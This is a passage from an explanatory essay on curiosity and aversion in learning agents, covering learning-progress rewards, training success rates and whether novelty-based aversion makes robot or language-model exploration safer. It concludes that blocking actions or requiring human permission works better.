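MAGELLAN also counts a loss of skill as progress, so the agent notices when it is forgetting something. This can make noise more attractive, because chance gains and losses cancel out over time, but their absolute sizes add up. Combining information from related goals should reduce this error but probably won't eliminate it.

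To find out at which success rate a language model learns most, developers could train copies of the same model on problems that they solve 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Each copy would need the same computing time, including time spent on groups of attempts that gave no signal, and the same final test on new problems. The best rate may well depend on the number of attempts per problem, so the comparison would be worth repeating with larger groups.

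### Would an aversion term make exploration safer?

None of these methods needs aversion to avoid hopeless problems, because a reward of zero is enough if something else offers more. If an agent has to choose one of several activities, subtracting 0.5 from every reward makes some rewards negative but doesn't change which activity is best. A negative reward for novelty matters mainly when the agent can also do nothing. Absolute Zero does use negative rewards, but for wrong or badly formatted answers, not for problems that are too hard.

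Aversion might be more useful for making exploration safer than for making learning faster. An agent's predictions are usually least reliable in unfamiliar situations, so it may not recognise a danger there. A warehouse robot that backs away from very strange things would probably have fewer accidents with them. It could also ask a person for help, as Hiolle and colleagues' robot did when its arousal was too high.

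But novelty is a poor measure of danger. A staircase is as dangerous to a wheeled robot on the hundredth day as on the first, while a new rug is harmless. If the robot's aversion depended on novelty, it would become less cautious around the staircase as the staircase became familiar. It could also approach the edge a centimetre at a time without any single step being novel enough to trigger its aversion.

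Other rewards can also override the agent's aversion. In the worked example of the two-system account, a very intense stimulus has a value of −0.24, so a task reward of 1 would easily outweigh it. The agent also has to do something dangerous at least once to learn from the penalty, unless it can predict the penalty from similar cases. To prevent serious accidents, designers would do better to block certain actions or require a person's permission for them.

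The same problem arises with language models. Zhao and colleagues report that a version of their system based on Llama 3.1 occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment", and recommend more work on safety-aware training. An aversion to difficult problems wouldn't prevent this, because harmful problems can be of any difficulty.

Strong aversion could also prevent an agent from learning. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an untrained agent that avoided all large prediction errors would avoid the learnable squares as well as the random ones. Designers could reduce this problem by letting the agent explore freely in a simulator and adding the aversion only when it moves to the real world. They would need to measure both accidents and learning to judge whether the aversion was worth having.
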